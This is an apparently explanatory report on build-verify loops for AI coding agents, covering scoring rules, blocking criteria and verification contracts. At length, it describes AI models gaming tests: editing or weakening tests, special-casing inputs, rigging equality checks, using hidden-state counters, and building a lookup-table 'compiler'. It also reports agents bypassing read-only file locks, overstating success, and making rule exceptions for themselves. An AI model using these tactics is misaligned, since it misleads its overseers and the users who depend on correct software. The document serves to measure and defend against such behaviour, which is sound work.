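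Maintainers' blocking criteria can be surprising. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints warnings, and for the whole program to use it. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, but the maintainer's criteria block the change because the first line would be separated from the rest if someone later changed where the function writes. That concern is fair, and inferring such expectations is part of what FrontierCode measures. In a loop, though, a criterion like this should either be in the builder's instructions or stay advisory, so that the builder doesn't spend its rounds guessing what is required.

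Subjective qualities have to be spelled out in more detail before anyone can grade them. When Anthropic built its loop with a separate evaluator, it turned judgments about design into gradable criteria, each with its own threshold. A round failed if it missed any one threshold.

### Why a single score picks the wrong fix

A single score that weights the new criteria and the old tests equally can rank a fix that breaks old tests above one that doesn't. Suppose the loop has two candidates. Fix A corrects all five outputs but breaks 2 of the 200 old tests. Fix B leaves the credit notes wrong but breaks no old tests.

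| Candidate | New criteria met | Old tests still passing | Weighted score | With a blocking regression tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A | 5 of 5 | 198 of 200 | 50 + 49.5 = 99.5% | Rejected |
| Fix B | 4 of 5 | 200 of 200 | 40 + 50 = 90% | Kept, and sent back for the credit notes |
| No change | 0 of 5 | 200 of 200 | 0 + 50 = 50% | Unfinished |

A loop that accepts anything above 95 percent would merge Fix A and break invoices that used to be correct for some customers. Fix A could break 39 old tests and still outscore Fix B, because each old test is worth only a quarter of a point and each new criterion is worth ten. With a blocking regression tier, Fix B is the better candidate. The loop doesn't accept it yet because one required criterion still fails, and the builder only has to fix that.

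Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If all 205 checks count equally, Fix B leads by 99.5 percent to 99.0, but a builder that changes nothing still scores 97.6 percent. For one broken test to outweigh all five new criteria, the old tests would need more than 99.5 percent of the total weight, and doing nothing would then score above 99.5 percent. Vrdoljak and colleagues avoid this by giving a condition such as "the project's own tests still pass" no weight, so meeting it adds nothing and failing it takes the score away.

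Their full rule combines partial credit with two kinds of hard limit:

- If a *gate* fails, for example because the builder edited the project's tests, the score is zero.
- If a *blocker* fails, the score is the weighted sum of the criteria or a fixed cap, such as 60 percent, whichever is lower.
- Otherwise, the score is the weighted sum.

A 60 percent cap lowers Fix A's score to 60 and leaves Fix B's at 90. Liu and colleagues also use a cap of 60, and acknowledge that they chose it as a policy rather than deriving it from maintainers' decisions. FrontierCode gives zero for any failed blocker. A cap protects a loop only if the score needed for acceptance is higher than the cap.

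*SWE-Game* (2026), a benchmark based on computer games, multiplies its measures for bug repair instead of adding them, so a zero on any one of them gives zero overall. Multiplying rules out a fix that fails completely on one measure, but not one that falls slightly short. If a team multiplied the share of new criteria met by the share of old tests still passing, Fix A would score 99 and Fix B 80, and the loop would pick the wrong candidate again.

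A team could also accept only a perfect score. This works as long as every item on the list is important enough to block a change. Once the list includes variable names, a correct fix can fail because of one, and somebody will lower the threshold to 95.

The strongest argument against blocking tiers is that they magnify errors in the tests. One wrong old test hardly changes a weighted score, but in a blocking tier it can cause the loop to reject a correct change. If each of 200 blocking tests independently had a 0.1 percent chance of failing a correct change, the loop would reject about 18 percent of correct changes. It is therefore worth finding the unstable tests first and keeping doubtful criteria out of the blocking tier.

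### How far anyone has tested this

There is little direct evidence, but *ExpertCrowd-SWE* comes closest because its scores can be calculated with and without the hard limits. Over 3,495 runs by seven models, failed blockers capped the score in 7.8 percent of runs, and failed gates reduced it to zero in 2.3 percent. Without these rules, the models' averages would rise by 1.1 to 3.7 points and their ranking would stay the same. Some of the zeroes made little difference, since the runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max that failed a gate had earned almost no credit.

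But averages over 100 tasks can hide what matters for a single change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about twice as high as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash over the whole benchmark, but on one task, about cancelling jobs in the queueing library Asynq, Opus scored zero on all five runs while DeepSeek averaged 75.6 percent. Vrdoljak and colleagues call this their clearest case of gates catching behaviour that would earn credit under ordinary tests. The strongest models also lost the most points to the rules overall, largely because they had more partial credit to lose. A loop with a very good builder therefore still needs its blocking criteria.

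In *DoGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's documentation scored higher for quality on average than Claude Opus 4.8's, 30.8 points against 27.1, but Opus delivered more patches with no critical defect. Opus led by only three patches out of 82 tasks, so this is only weak evidence that the two measures can rank models differently.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 303 repair tasks in *SWE-Gate* around requests that maintainers had made in real code reviews, such as keeping an existing interface usable. Each task has one test for the fault and another for the maintainer's requirement, which the first test would miss. Four models produced 644 repairs that fixed the fault, but 221 of them (34.3 percent) broke the requirement, even though the agents had it in writing. The share is probably lower in everyday work, because He and colleagues chose requirements that a natural-looking fix could violate.

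They also ran the tasks without showing the agents the requirement. Stating it raised the share of tasks that met both conditions from 41.3 to 52.8 percent for GPT-5.5, the best of the four models, and by 1.0 to 4.9 points for the other three. All four fixed the fault itself less often when they were shown the requirement, by 0.7 to 9.9 points. Each model attempted each task once per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise. The study is good support for writing such requirements down beforehand and testing them separately. It doesn't show that failing them must block acceptance, since a weighted score that included the same tests would also have registered the failures.

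FrontierCode's figures are harder to use. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81 percent lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, where a false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. But FrontierCode's graders differ in many other ways, including more than 40 hours of a maintainer's work on each task, so it's impossible to tell how much of the reduction came from the blocking rule.

None of these benchmarks ran a loop. Settling the question would require sending the same requests through two loops that differ only in whether they accept on a score or on blocking tiers, then counting the damage that reached users. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. For now, the case for blocking tiers rests on the arithmetic and on how maintainers already decide what to merge.

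### The ratchet, and changing what used to be right

When the loop accepts the rounding fix, the five new tests join the 200 old ones to check for regressions in the next round. From then on, under a *ratchet rule*, nobody may remove or weaken an accepted criterion as part of a code change. Removing or weakening one requires a separate decision with its own approval.

The same idea helps with old faults that nobody has time to repair. Suppose a new linter rule finds 340 violations in the invoicing program. Blocking every change until someone fixes them would stop all work, and the team would probably weaken the rule within a day. The Agents Playbook recommends recording the existing violations in a baseline that may only shrink. Any new violation fails the check, so the team can enforce the rule from the day it writes it.

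A ratchet also needs a release, because old behaviour sometimes has to change. Suppose the tax authority requires businesses to round the tax on each line from January. Two lines of $1.03 should then total $2.26 again, and the test that requires $2.27 is wrong. If the builder gets this request along with the frozen tests, it can only fail the task or alter the tests.

A person should settle the conflict before the builder starts. The decision should name the tests that will change, their old and new expected values, the reason, and the person who approved it. Someone then updates those tests, leaves the others frozen, and runs the suite on the old code. Every updated test should fail and every other test should pass. If an updated test passes, it doesn't capture the new rule. If any other test fails, the edit changed more than was approved. Before the builder begins, the loop records a new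 baseline with the updated tests as fail-to-pass tests. Settling the tests before the build prevents anyone from loosening a criterion to rescue a change that has already failed it.

Sometimes the builder discovers halfway through the job that a test is wrong. It should be able to stop and report the conflict, citing the test and the sentence in the specification that contradicts it. An outright ban on changing tests doesn't provide for this. ZenML's *LLMOps database* summarises an earlier Anthropic design for long-running agents, in which the instructions tell the agent that removing or editing tests is "unacceptable". Despite the strong wording, this is only an instruction, and *Bounded Loops* points out that a rule which exists only in the prompt relies on the very agent that might break it. The comparison with the frozen copies in tier 1 enforces the rule, and the option to report a conflict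 gives an honest builder an alternative to failing.

### The Verification Contract

A tiered list sets out what must hold, but it can leave open how much evidence is enough and what nobody has decided yet. Sion and April propose a document that covers both, which they call a *Verification Contract*. For each requirement, it has three parts:

- *Guarantees* are specific claims that a test could show to be false.
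- *Required evidence* names the techniques and thresholds that would support each guarantee.
- *Open questions* are points that the specification doesn't settle.

Their example is a service in which users may read only their own documents. One guarantee is that no user's request returns another user's document, whether through direct access, a list, a search, page-by-page browsing or an export. Other guarantees cover requests without a login, expired logins and deleted documents. The evidence includes tests of whole request sequences, fuzzing of document numbers, and mutation testing, in which someone plants faults in the access checks and the tests must catch every one. The open question is whether an administrator may read everything.

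An agent may draft the contract, but a person approves it before any code is written, so that the builder can't shape the claims to suit its code. Sion and April want people to inspect this document instead of the code. Its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, so it is practical to read even when the program is too large to review line by line.

For the tax rule, a short contract could guarantee that every total follows the rule and that every total that was right stays right. As evidence, it could require checking all 10,000 one-line invoices up to $100 (which a computer can do in seconds), checking a large random sample of longer invoices, and running the old tests. The open question would be which way to round an exact half cent, which affects every invoice whose subtotal ends in a 5, about one in ten. Until the accountant answers, the criteria should accept either result.

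Sion and April ran into this problem in an experiment on three small services. Their verifiers worked directly from the specification, so the contract itself remains untested. In 2 of 15 runs, a verifier's tests blocked a correct program even after the researchers had set aside the tests that their reference program failed. The tests required the service to accept passwords made of characters that a computer cannot encode, which the specification didn't address. If the verifier had listed this as an open question, it would not have blocked a correct program.

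The experiment also suggests looking for such questions before verifiers see any code. Verifiers that worked from the specification first raised at least one in 91 percent of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one service, including what ignoring upper and lower case means for letters outside the basic English set. Specification-first verifiers that used the same model as the builder raised that point in 7 of 10 runs. A verifier that started from the finished code never raised it, probably because code already contains an answer to every such question, even if nobody considered it. But no verifier raised the one open question in Sion and April's own example, whether an administrator may read every document, so the person who approves a contract can't assume that its list of questions is complete.

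## How builders game tests, and how often

Even when the criteria are fixed in advance, the builder can choose how to meet them, and builders have found ways that don't help the program's users.

### Ways to pass without doing the work

The crudest method is to edit or delete the test. In the invoicing program, the builder would change the expected total from $2.27 to $2.26, and the faulty code would pass. Such edits often come with a plausible explanation. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) planted a mistake in a test and instructed Claude Sonnet 3.7 to leave the tests alone, and to stop and report any that looked wrong. The model instead reversed the test's condition and added a comment that correctly explained why the original could not be right.

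A builder that writes its own tests can write tests that check nothing. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) had agents add features to a numerical library and write tests for them. Because those tests counted towards the grade, Yan and Kjolstad audited the results for empty tests, old tests that an agent had weakened, and patches that made no real change to the code.

*Special-casing the tested inputs* leaves the tests untouched, as in the special case for two lines of $1.03. GPT-4.1 did something similar in Sphinx, a documentation generator. It wrote code that checked for the exact name used in the test and returned the expected text.

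A builder can also *alter how results are compared*. The programming language Python lets programmers define what "equal" means for a new type of object. The invoicing program could therefore return a money object that equals every amount, and a test comparing $2.26 with $2.27 would pass. When an altered test in the web framework Django required one error code to match two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped it in an object that was equal to any string.

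*Keeping hidden state* means making the answer depend on what the program did earlier. If one test required an invoice to total $2.26 and another required the same invoice to total $2.27, the builder could count the calls and return a different total each time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added such a counter to Django's database code. When a contradictory test required two objects to be both unequal and equal, OpenAI's o3 made them unequal until the program had checked which came first, and equal from then on.

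*Building features that work only separately* can happen without any trick. Suppose the company adds discounts to its invoices, and tax is due on the discounted price. The builder writes the discount code and the tax code separately, and each passes its own test. But the tax code still uses the full price, so on a $100 invoice with a 10 percent discount and a 10 percent tax, the customer pays $100 instead of $99.

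Finally, a builder can copy a finished answer, if one exists. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An auditing model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Copying is a bigger problem for a benchmark than for a build-verify loop, because a copied fix may be good code, and a bug in a company's private software is unlikely to have a published fix.

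*The Verification Horizon* reports how often several of these behaviours occurred while the Qwen Team was training one of its models on programming tasks. An automated review found code fitted too closely to the visible tests in 30 percent of runs, tampering with the scripts that run the tests in 8.3 percent, and tampering with the tests or their expected results in 3.7 percent. Runs that tampered with the scripts passed 41 percent of the time and runs that retrieved an existing solution passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall. The lower pass rate for tampering doesn't mean it is harmless, since the team had already blocked some of the easier routes and a builder may be more likely to tamper when it is stuck.

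### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

A passing test normally doesn't reveal whether the builder earned it. Zhong and colleagues got around this by giving builders tasks with no honest solution. They started from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from public Python projects, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming puzzles. They then had a language model change the tests to contradict the written description, in one of two ways:

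- In the *one-off* version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a function that should return 2 for a certain input has to return 3.
- In the *conflicting* version, the correct test stays and a contradictory copy joins it.

The researchers told the builder to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a flawed test. A pass therefore means that the builder broke the specification. To check this, they ran each altered SWE-bench task's tests on the original fix and on the unchanged program, and removed the task if either one passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks in each version. The LiveCodeBench set had 103 tasks in each version and did not go through this check.

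GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent, o3 passed 49 percent, and all eight models averaged 38 percent.

GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off puzzles. In the main puzzle experiment, builders had no tools and could only submit an answer, so they could not edit the tests as they could on the SWE-bench tasks. The low rate therefore may not mean that builders behave better on small problems.

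The models also gamed the tests in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of the cases where they passed. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, with test editing, special-casing, altered comparisons and hidden state each appearing in at least 14 percent of cases. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the inputs. Comparing the test files with frozen copies would therefore have caught most of the gaming by Claude models but missed much of the gaming by GPT-5. A check that catches nearly all gaming by one model may miss much more when a team switches its builder to another.

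In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found that the easier a SWE-bench task was in its original form, the more often builders passed the impossible version, which requires gaming the tests. The researchers suggest that a builder has to understand the code before it can find a way around the tests. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by contrast, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants. The results are compatible. *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful gaming, and even its easy tasks have no honest solution. Thaman's harder variants may instead show what happens when an honest solution exists but the builder struggles to find it.

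The 76 percent figure is how often GPT-5 games the tests when a test is wrong, not how often it does so across ordinary jobs. If one job in 50 had such a test and the same rate held, about 1.5 percent of all jobs would end with a gamed pass. The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the researchers changed only the wording of the prompt. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence that builders can game tests than of how often current ones do.

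### High scores on programs that don't work

An impossible task detects gaming only where the tests and the specification disagree. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied the more common case, where the tests are right but incomplete. Their builders wrote 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

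Each task has a specification and two test suites. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine features in the way a real user would, but require nothing that the specification doesn't already imply. The researchers' own version of each program passes both suites, so a complete solution is possible. They then calculate

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

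A program that passes 95 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the held-out tests has a gap of 35 points.

Nearly every builder scored close to 100 percent on the visible tests, regardless of model, but the held-out scores varied widely. For the builder using Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 points across three methods of managing its attempts. A team looking only at the visible results could hardly have distinguished the good programs from the bad ones.

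The gap grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of their own version of the program (they give 28 in their summary). The largest gap was 21 points in programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those above 25,000.

The slope of 27 points applies only to the worst runs, though the average gap grew too. Program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs had features that interacted in difficult ways, and some long ones split neatly into parts. Since every program started from little more than an outline, we can infer little from the trend about a one-line repair to a large program that already works.

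In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" matched each test program to its entry in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

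Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out tests, so it was incomplete but could compile some programs outside the visible tests. The software managing the run kept the version with the highest score on the visible tests, so it selected the lookup table Codex wrote later over the genuine compiler. A build-verify loop that ranks attempts by visible tests would make the same choice.

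The other case was a database that understands SQL, the standard language for querying data. The builder wrote separate code for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. The database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. When a single query joined employees to departments and then grouped them by department, the grouping code couldn't find the department column because the joining code had no way to pass it on. The task had only 15 visible and 11 held-out tests, so each held-out test was worth about nine points and the exact percentage means little. The failure is still clear, and it matters because almost everyone who uses a database combines these kinds of features.

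### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but most of what they measured was arguably unfinished work. They acknowledge that deliberate exploits were rare and that the SQL builder was not cheating on purpose. Failures to combine features were much more common.

The invoicing example shows that the gap is a poor measure of intent. The fix that always rounds up is an honest mistake, but it passes all three visible tests and fails both held-out ones, so its gap is 100 points. Adding a special case for two lines of $1.03 to the old program is a deliberate cheat, but its gap is only 50 points because the one-line invoice still comes out right.

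Zhao and colleagues provide similar evidence from a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Nobody had developed it against SpecBench's tests, so it could not have gamed them. It still showed a gap of 14.5 points, passing 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Its developers had relied on a well-known test suite that contains only valid programs. About half of SpecBench's held-out compiler tests come from that suite, so the gap would probably have been larger with entirely new tests.

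A small gap doesn't prove that the work is good. Some builders on the compiler task had a gap of zero because their programs didn't work at all. The held-out pass rate should be read first, and then the gap, which shows how misleading the visible result was.

This ambiguity helps explain why studies disagree about whether more capable models game tests more often. Rogero notes that Cursor and *ImpossibleBench* generally found that they do, except for the GPT models in Cursor's study and the Claude models in *ImpossibleBench*. SpecBench found the opposite, as one would expect if most of its gap is unfinished work, because a more capable model finishes more of the job.

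Incompetence cannot explain every case. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, checked whether models took prohibited shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five did, and that when asked afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

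Even a model's written reasoning doesn't settle what it intended. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes, but the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop Django from relying on outdated database settings, but the altered test required the outdated setting to take priority. The model followed the test and justified this as "backward compatibility", meaning that old configurations would still work. The researchers could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, and a programmer could make the same argument in good faith.

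An acceptance check doesn't need to determine whether the builder cheated or misunderstood, because the customer who pays $2.26 instead of $2.27 is equally affected either way. For this reason, *The Verification Horizon* treats gaming as a special case of false acceptance. The check must catch both cheating and misunderstanding, and one method is unlikely to do that. A search for edited tests or suspicious reasoning would find nothing wrong with the SQL database. Held-out tests would expose the database but might miss a builder that weakened a test for behavior the held-out tests don't cover.

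*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting gaming on LiveCodeBench problems: held-out tests, judging models, and a check for edited test files. The judging model was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and held-out tests added very little. Held-out tests revealed almost everything in SpecBench, but the two studies dealt with different failures, both of which a loop will encounter. Gabor and colleagues were looking for deliberate shortcuts in short programs, where a special case is easy to spot. Zhao and colleagues mostly found large programs whose parts looked reasonable but did not fit together.

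The builder's intent matters once the check has rejected a change. A builder that made an honest mistake can use the counterexample to correct it, but one that is gaming the tests may add the counterexample to its list of special cases.

### Rates for models in use in late 2026

The most recent independent figures come from Gray Swan (2026), a security company that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. It pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results for individual models. The non-profit Center for AI Safety released CheatBench two months earlier, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports its results.

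Developers publish their own figures in launch announcements and in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a set of impossible coding tasks. OpenAI reports testing whether a model stays within the target it is allowed to work on.

| Measure | What counts | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|
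| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task, in 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| CheatBench, October 2026 | Shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work | Claude Opus 5.5 11%; Muse Spark 1.3 39% | Gemini and DeepSeek 75%; Grok 78% |
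| Anthropic's impossible coding tasks, April 2026 | Gaming a task that has no honest solution | Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to | Claude Opus 4.6 45.0%, or 37.5% when told not to |
| OpenAI's scope test, September 2026 | Going beyond the authorised target on a difficult or impossible task | GPT-6 Astra 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol 48% |

Gray Swan's results are good evidence that the choice of model matters. Under the same test, the highest rate was almost 80 times the lowest, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The results do not show how often any of these models would game the tests in a particular company's loop, because they depend a lot on which temptations the testers chose for the 25 scenarios, and the benchmark covers agents' work in general, not just software repairs.

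Even the lowest rate can add up over many tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that developers should aim for a rate of almost zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At 0.8 percent, a builder with 100 independent opportunities has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1 percent, the chance is about 98 percent.

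CheatBench broadly supports Gray Swan's ranking of the models but not its cheating rates. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the models that IT Brew lists, and Grok did worst, but the rate for Opus was almost three times what Gray Swan measured. Both figures could be right, because a benchmark with more tempting shortcuts or a broader definition of cheating will produce a higher rate for the same model. Part of the idea for CheatBench came from freelance-style jobs in which, for example, an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Such a case is weak evidence about whether the same agent would edit a test.

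Anthropic's impossible tasks are closer to a builder's work, and they show that the problem continued into 2026. But like *ImpossibleBench*, they measure what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Results for one model also vary between tests of this kind. Rogero cites METR, an independent evaluation group, which saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to game the task in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. That figure includes cases where the gaming failed.

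OpenAI's fall from 48 percent to zero is a large improvement, but it does not show that builders game tests less, because a builder can edit only the files it has permission to edit and still special-case every test. In a change log for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence about everyday work because the tasks are realistic and numerous. However, it only compares two models, and it depends on a monitor that may miss some kinds of gaming more than others.

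Evidence from real users is scarcer. Rogero describes an August 2026 study in which the research group Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that lied about succeeding or weakened the monitoring and review of their work. Both were common, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. The sessions come closest to ordinary use because they were not designed to tempt the agents. However, overstating success isn't the same as gaming a test, and most sessions with a person present differ from a loop that runs alone overnight.

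A team can use Zhong and colleagues' method to get a figure for its own loop. It would take jobs that the builder normally completes, change one expected value in each so that it contradicts the specification, and run the jobs through a copy of the loop. For the invoicing program, one test might require two lines of $1.03 to total $2.28. The right outcome is a report that the test and the tax rule conflict, and any change that the loop accepts is a false acceptance. Twenty such jobs would reveal a serious problem but could miss a rare one. Even if the loop accepted none of them, the true false acceptance rate could be as high as 14 percent.

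## Limiting what the builder can see and change

A team that finds its loop accepting gamed changes can switch to another model, but it can also remove opportunities to game the tests. It can control which tests the builder can read, what the builder's instructions say, whether the builder may stop without a passing result, and where grading happens. Each control leaves gaps, so a loop normally needs several.

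### Which tests the builder can read or edit

In the main *ImpossibleBench* experiments, where the tests contradict the task, builders could read and change the tests. Zhong and colleagues then ran two restricted versions of the SWE-bench part. In one, they hid the tests. In the other, they let builders read the tests but undid any edits to them before scoring.

Hiding the tests cut gaming to almost zero. This was nearly inevitable, because a builder can't aim for a wrong answer it has never seen, so the result doesn't show that the builders had become more honest. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, probably because tests specify details that a description leaves out. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), for example, the small model Phi-4 solved 23.6 percent of problems at the first attempt without seeing the tests and 54.7 percent when it saw them all.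 A stronger builder may need to see the tests less.

Making the tests read-only stopped builders from editing them and restored legitimate performance. This worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed tests mainly by editing them, but builders could still special-case inputs or alter comparisons.

A loop can combine the two policies. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) had agents extend their own programs through 5 to 15 successive requests. Many requests came with public checks that let the agent confirm it had understood the instructions. The grader used its own cases, mostly hidden, so that tuning the program to the public checks would not be enough to pass. The invoicing company could do the same by giving the builder the 200 old tests and the five new ones as read-only files, and holding back the invoices with two lines of $1.07 and a single line of $1.04.

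The company also has to decide what to tell the builder when a held-out test fails. Saying only that it failed is safe but not very helpful. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models told only that verification had failed repaired between a third and a half of their mistakes in one round. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents rebuilding a data table get slightly more information. They see the name and result of each of 222 hidden tests but never the test's code, so they learn which behaviour is wrong but not how the test checks it.

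The full error message from a held-out test can reveal the answer. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports that running its held-out tests on a wrong program could print the exact text that the tests expected. For the invoicing program, "expected $2.35, got $2.36" would help an honest builder find the mistake, but it would also let a builder hard-code $2.35 for that invoice. The loop can still pass the message on, but the test then becomes visible, and someone has to write a new held-out one. A test with two lines of $1.17, which should total $2.57, would catch the same mistake.

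To keep the builder from editing tests, Anthropic recommends saving the failing test to the project before the fix begins, then using a hook to block changes to test files while the builder works. Alternatively, a reviewer can reject any change that modifies a test. The hook stops the builder at once, before it spends an hour building on an altered test.

A lock that the builder can remove is weak protection, though. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model simulate the user and the computer from there. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. All three models tested sometimes got around the protection, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so most often. The locked file was part of the program, not a test, but a builder with the same permissions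 could unlock a test file too. The grader should therefore always restore the frozen tests before running them.

### What instructions can do

Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings on the puzzles whose tests contradicted each other. All four forbade changing the tests:

- The loosest told the builder to follow the specification and pass all the tests.
- The next dropped the demand to pass the tests.
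- A stricter version asked the builder to look for flawed tests, and added that a correct program mattered more than passing them.
- The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape the code to pass.

GPT-5 and o3 gamed the tests on more than 85 percent of the puzzles with either of the two loosest wordings. The strictest wording lowered GPT-5's rate to 1 percent, but o3's only to 33 percent. None of the wordings made a statistically significant difference to performance on the original puzzles.

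The effect of strict wording mostly disappeared on realistic software. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, replacing a loose wording with a strict one reduced GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent. The study doesn't establish why. A builder working in a large program has more to read and more ways to pass, and its instructions may lose influence as it works.

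The effect of a written prohibition also varies between models. Lim and Neo repeated the read-only scenario after adding an explicit prohibition to the agent's standing instructions file. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the protection, but Kimi K3 continued.

Telling a model to ignore tests it can see can have almost no effect, so the loop has to hide any test that must not influence the builder. *Artificial or Just Artful?* also showed models the tests while telling them not to use them. Depending on the model, seeing every test led to 213 to 230 more solved problems without that instruction and 211 to 227 more with it.

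Rules can also do damage when they conflict with the task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and tested them on small programs. One rule required the agents to do exactly what the task specified. Another required them to add idempotency keys, labels that prevent a repeated request from being processed twice, which were not part of the tasks. OpenAI's Codex followed the second rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported success while failing more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests passed because it had based them on the same reading of the rules. Each combination ran only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but checking standing rules against the specification before a run could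 help teams catch such conflicts.

Dhuri also placed a gate, an ordinary filter that blocked forbidden requests, between three of the agents and a simulated online service. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every one. The numbers are too small to tell whether the file reduced the attempts. The gate's protection did not depend on whether an agent had read the rules or would follow them.

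### Letting the builder stop without passing

The strict wording on SWE-bench already told builders to stop and explain a flawed test, but doing so did not end the run. They had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, and each failed submission came back with the failing tests. Zhong and colleagues then let builders end the run immediately by submitting a set phrase asking for human help.

On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original tasks fell slightly, presumably because builders sometimes gave up on tasks they could have finished. OpenAI's models, at least, seem to have done much of their gaming because they had no acceptable way to fail.

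Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide newer and broader evidence in *Knowing When to Stop*. They added obstacles to solvable repair tasks, such as a folder that the agent could not write to. Some obstacles required outside help, while others went away on a second try. Giving agents a tool for calling a person cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. It also cut the share in which agents had enough evidence to stop but then tried something improper, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, from 3.89 to 0.68 percent.

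The study shows that an exit can prevent bad behaviour other than gaming by a stuck builder. It doesn't directly show that the tool reduces gaming, because the obstacles were in the computer's setup, not the tests. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool and barely improved, so the tool has the same weakness that Claude Opus 4.1 revealed in the earlier experiment. A few agents called for help on tasks where a retry would have worked.

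In Chen and colleagues' study, nearly every request for help named the obstacle, but 35.7 percent only partly described what the agent had done and tested so far. Giving the builder's report separate fields for the obstacle, the evidence, the work completed, the checks still missing and the help needed would make those omissions obvious.

The loop has to accept such a report as a proper way to finish. If it instead starts a new builder on the same job with the same faulty test, reporting the fault no longer ends the job, and a builder may eventually game the test.

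### Keeping the grading out of reach

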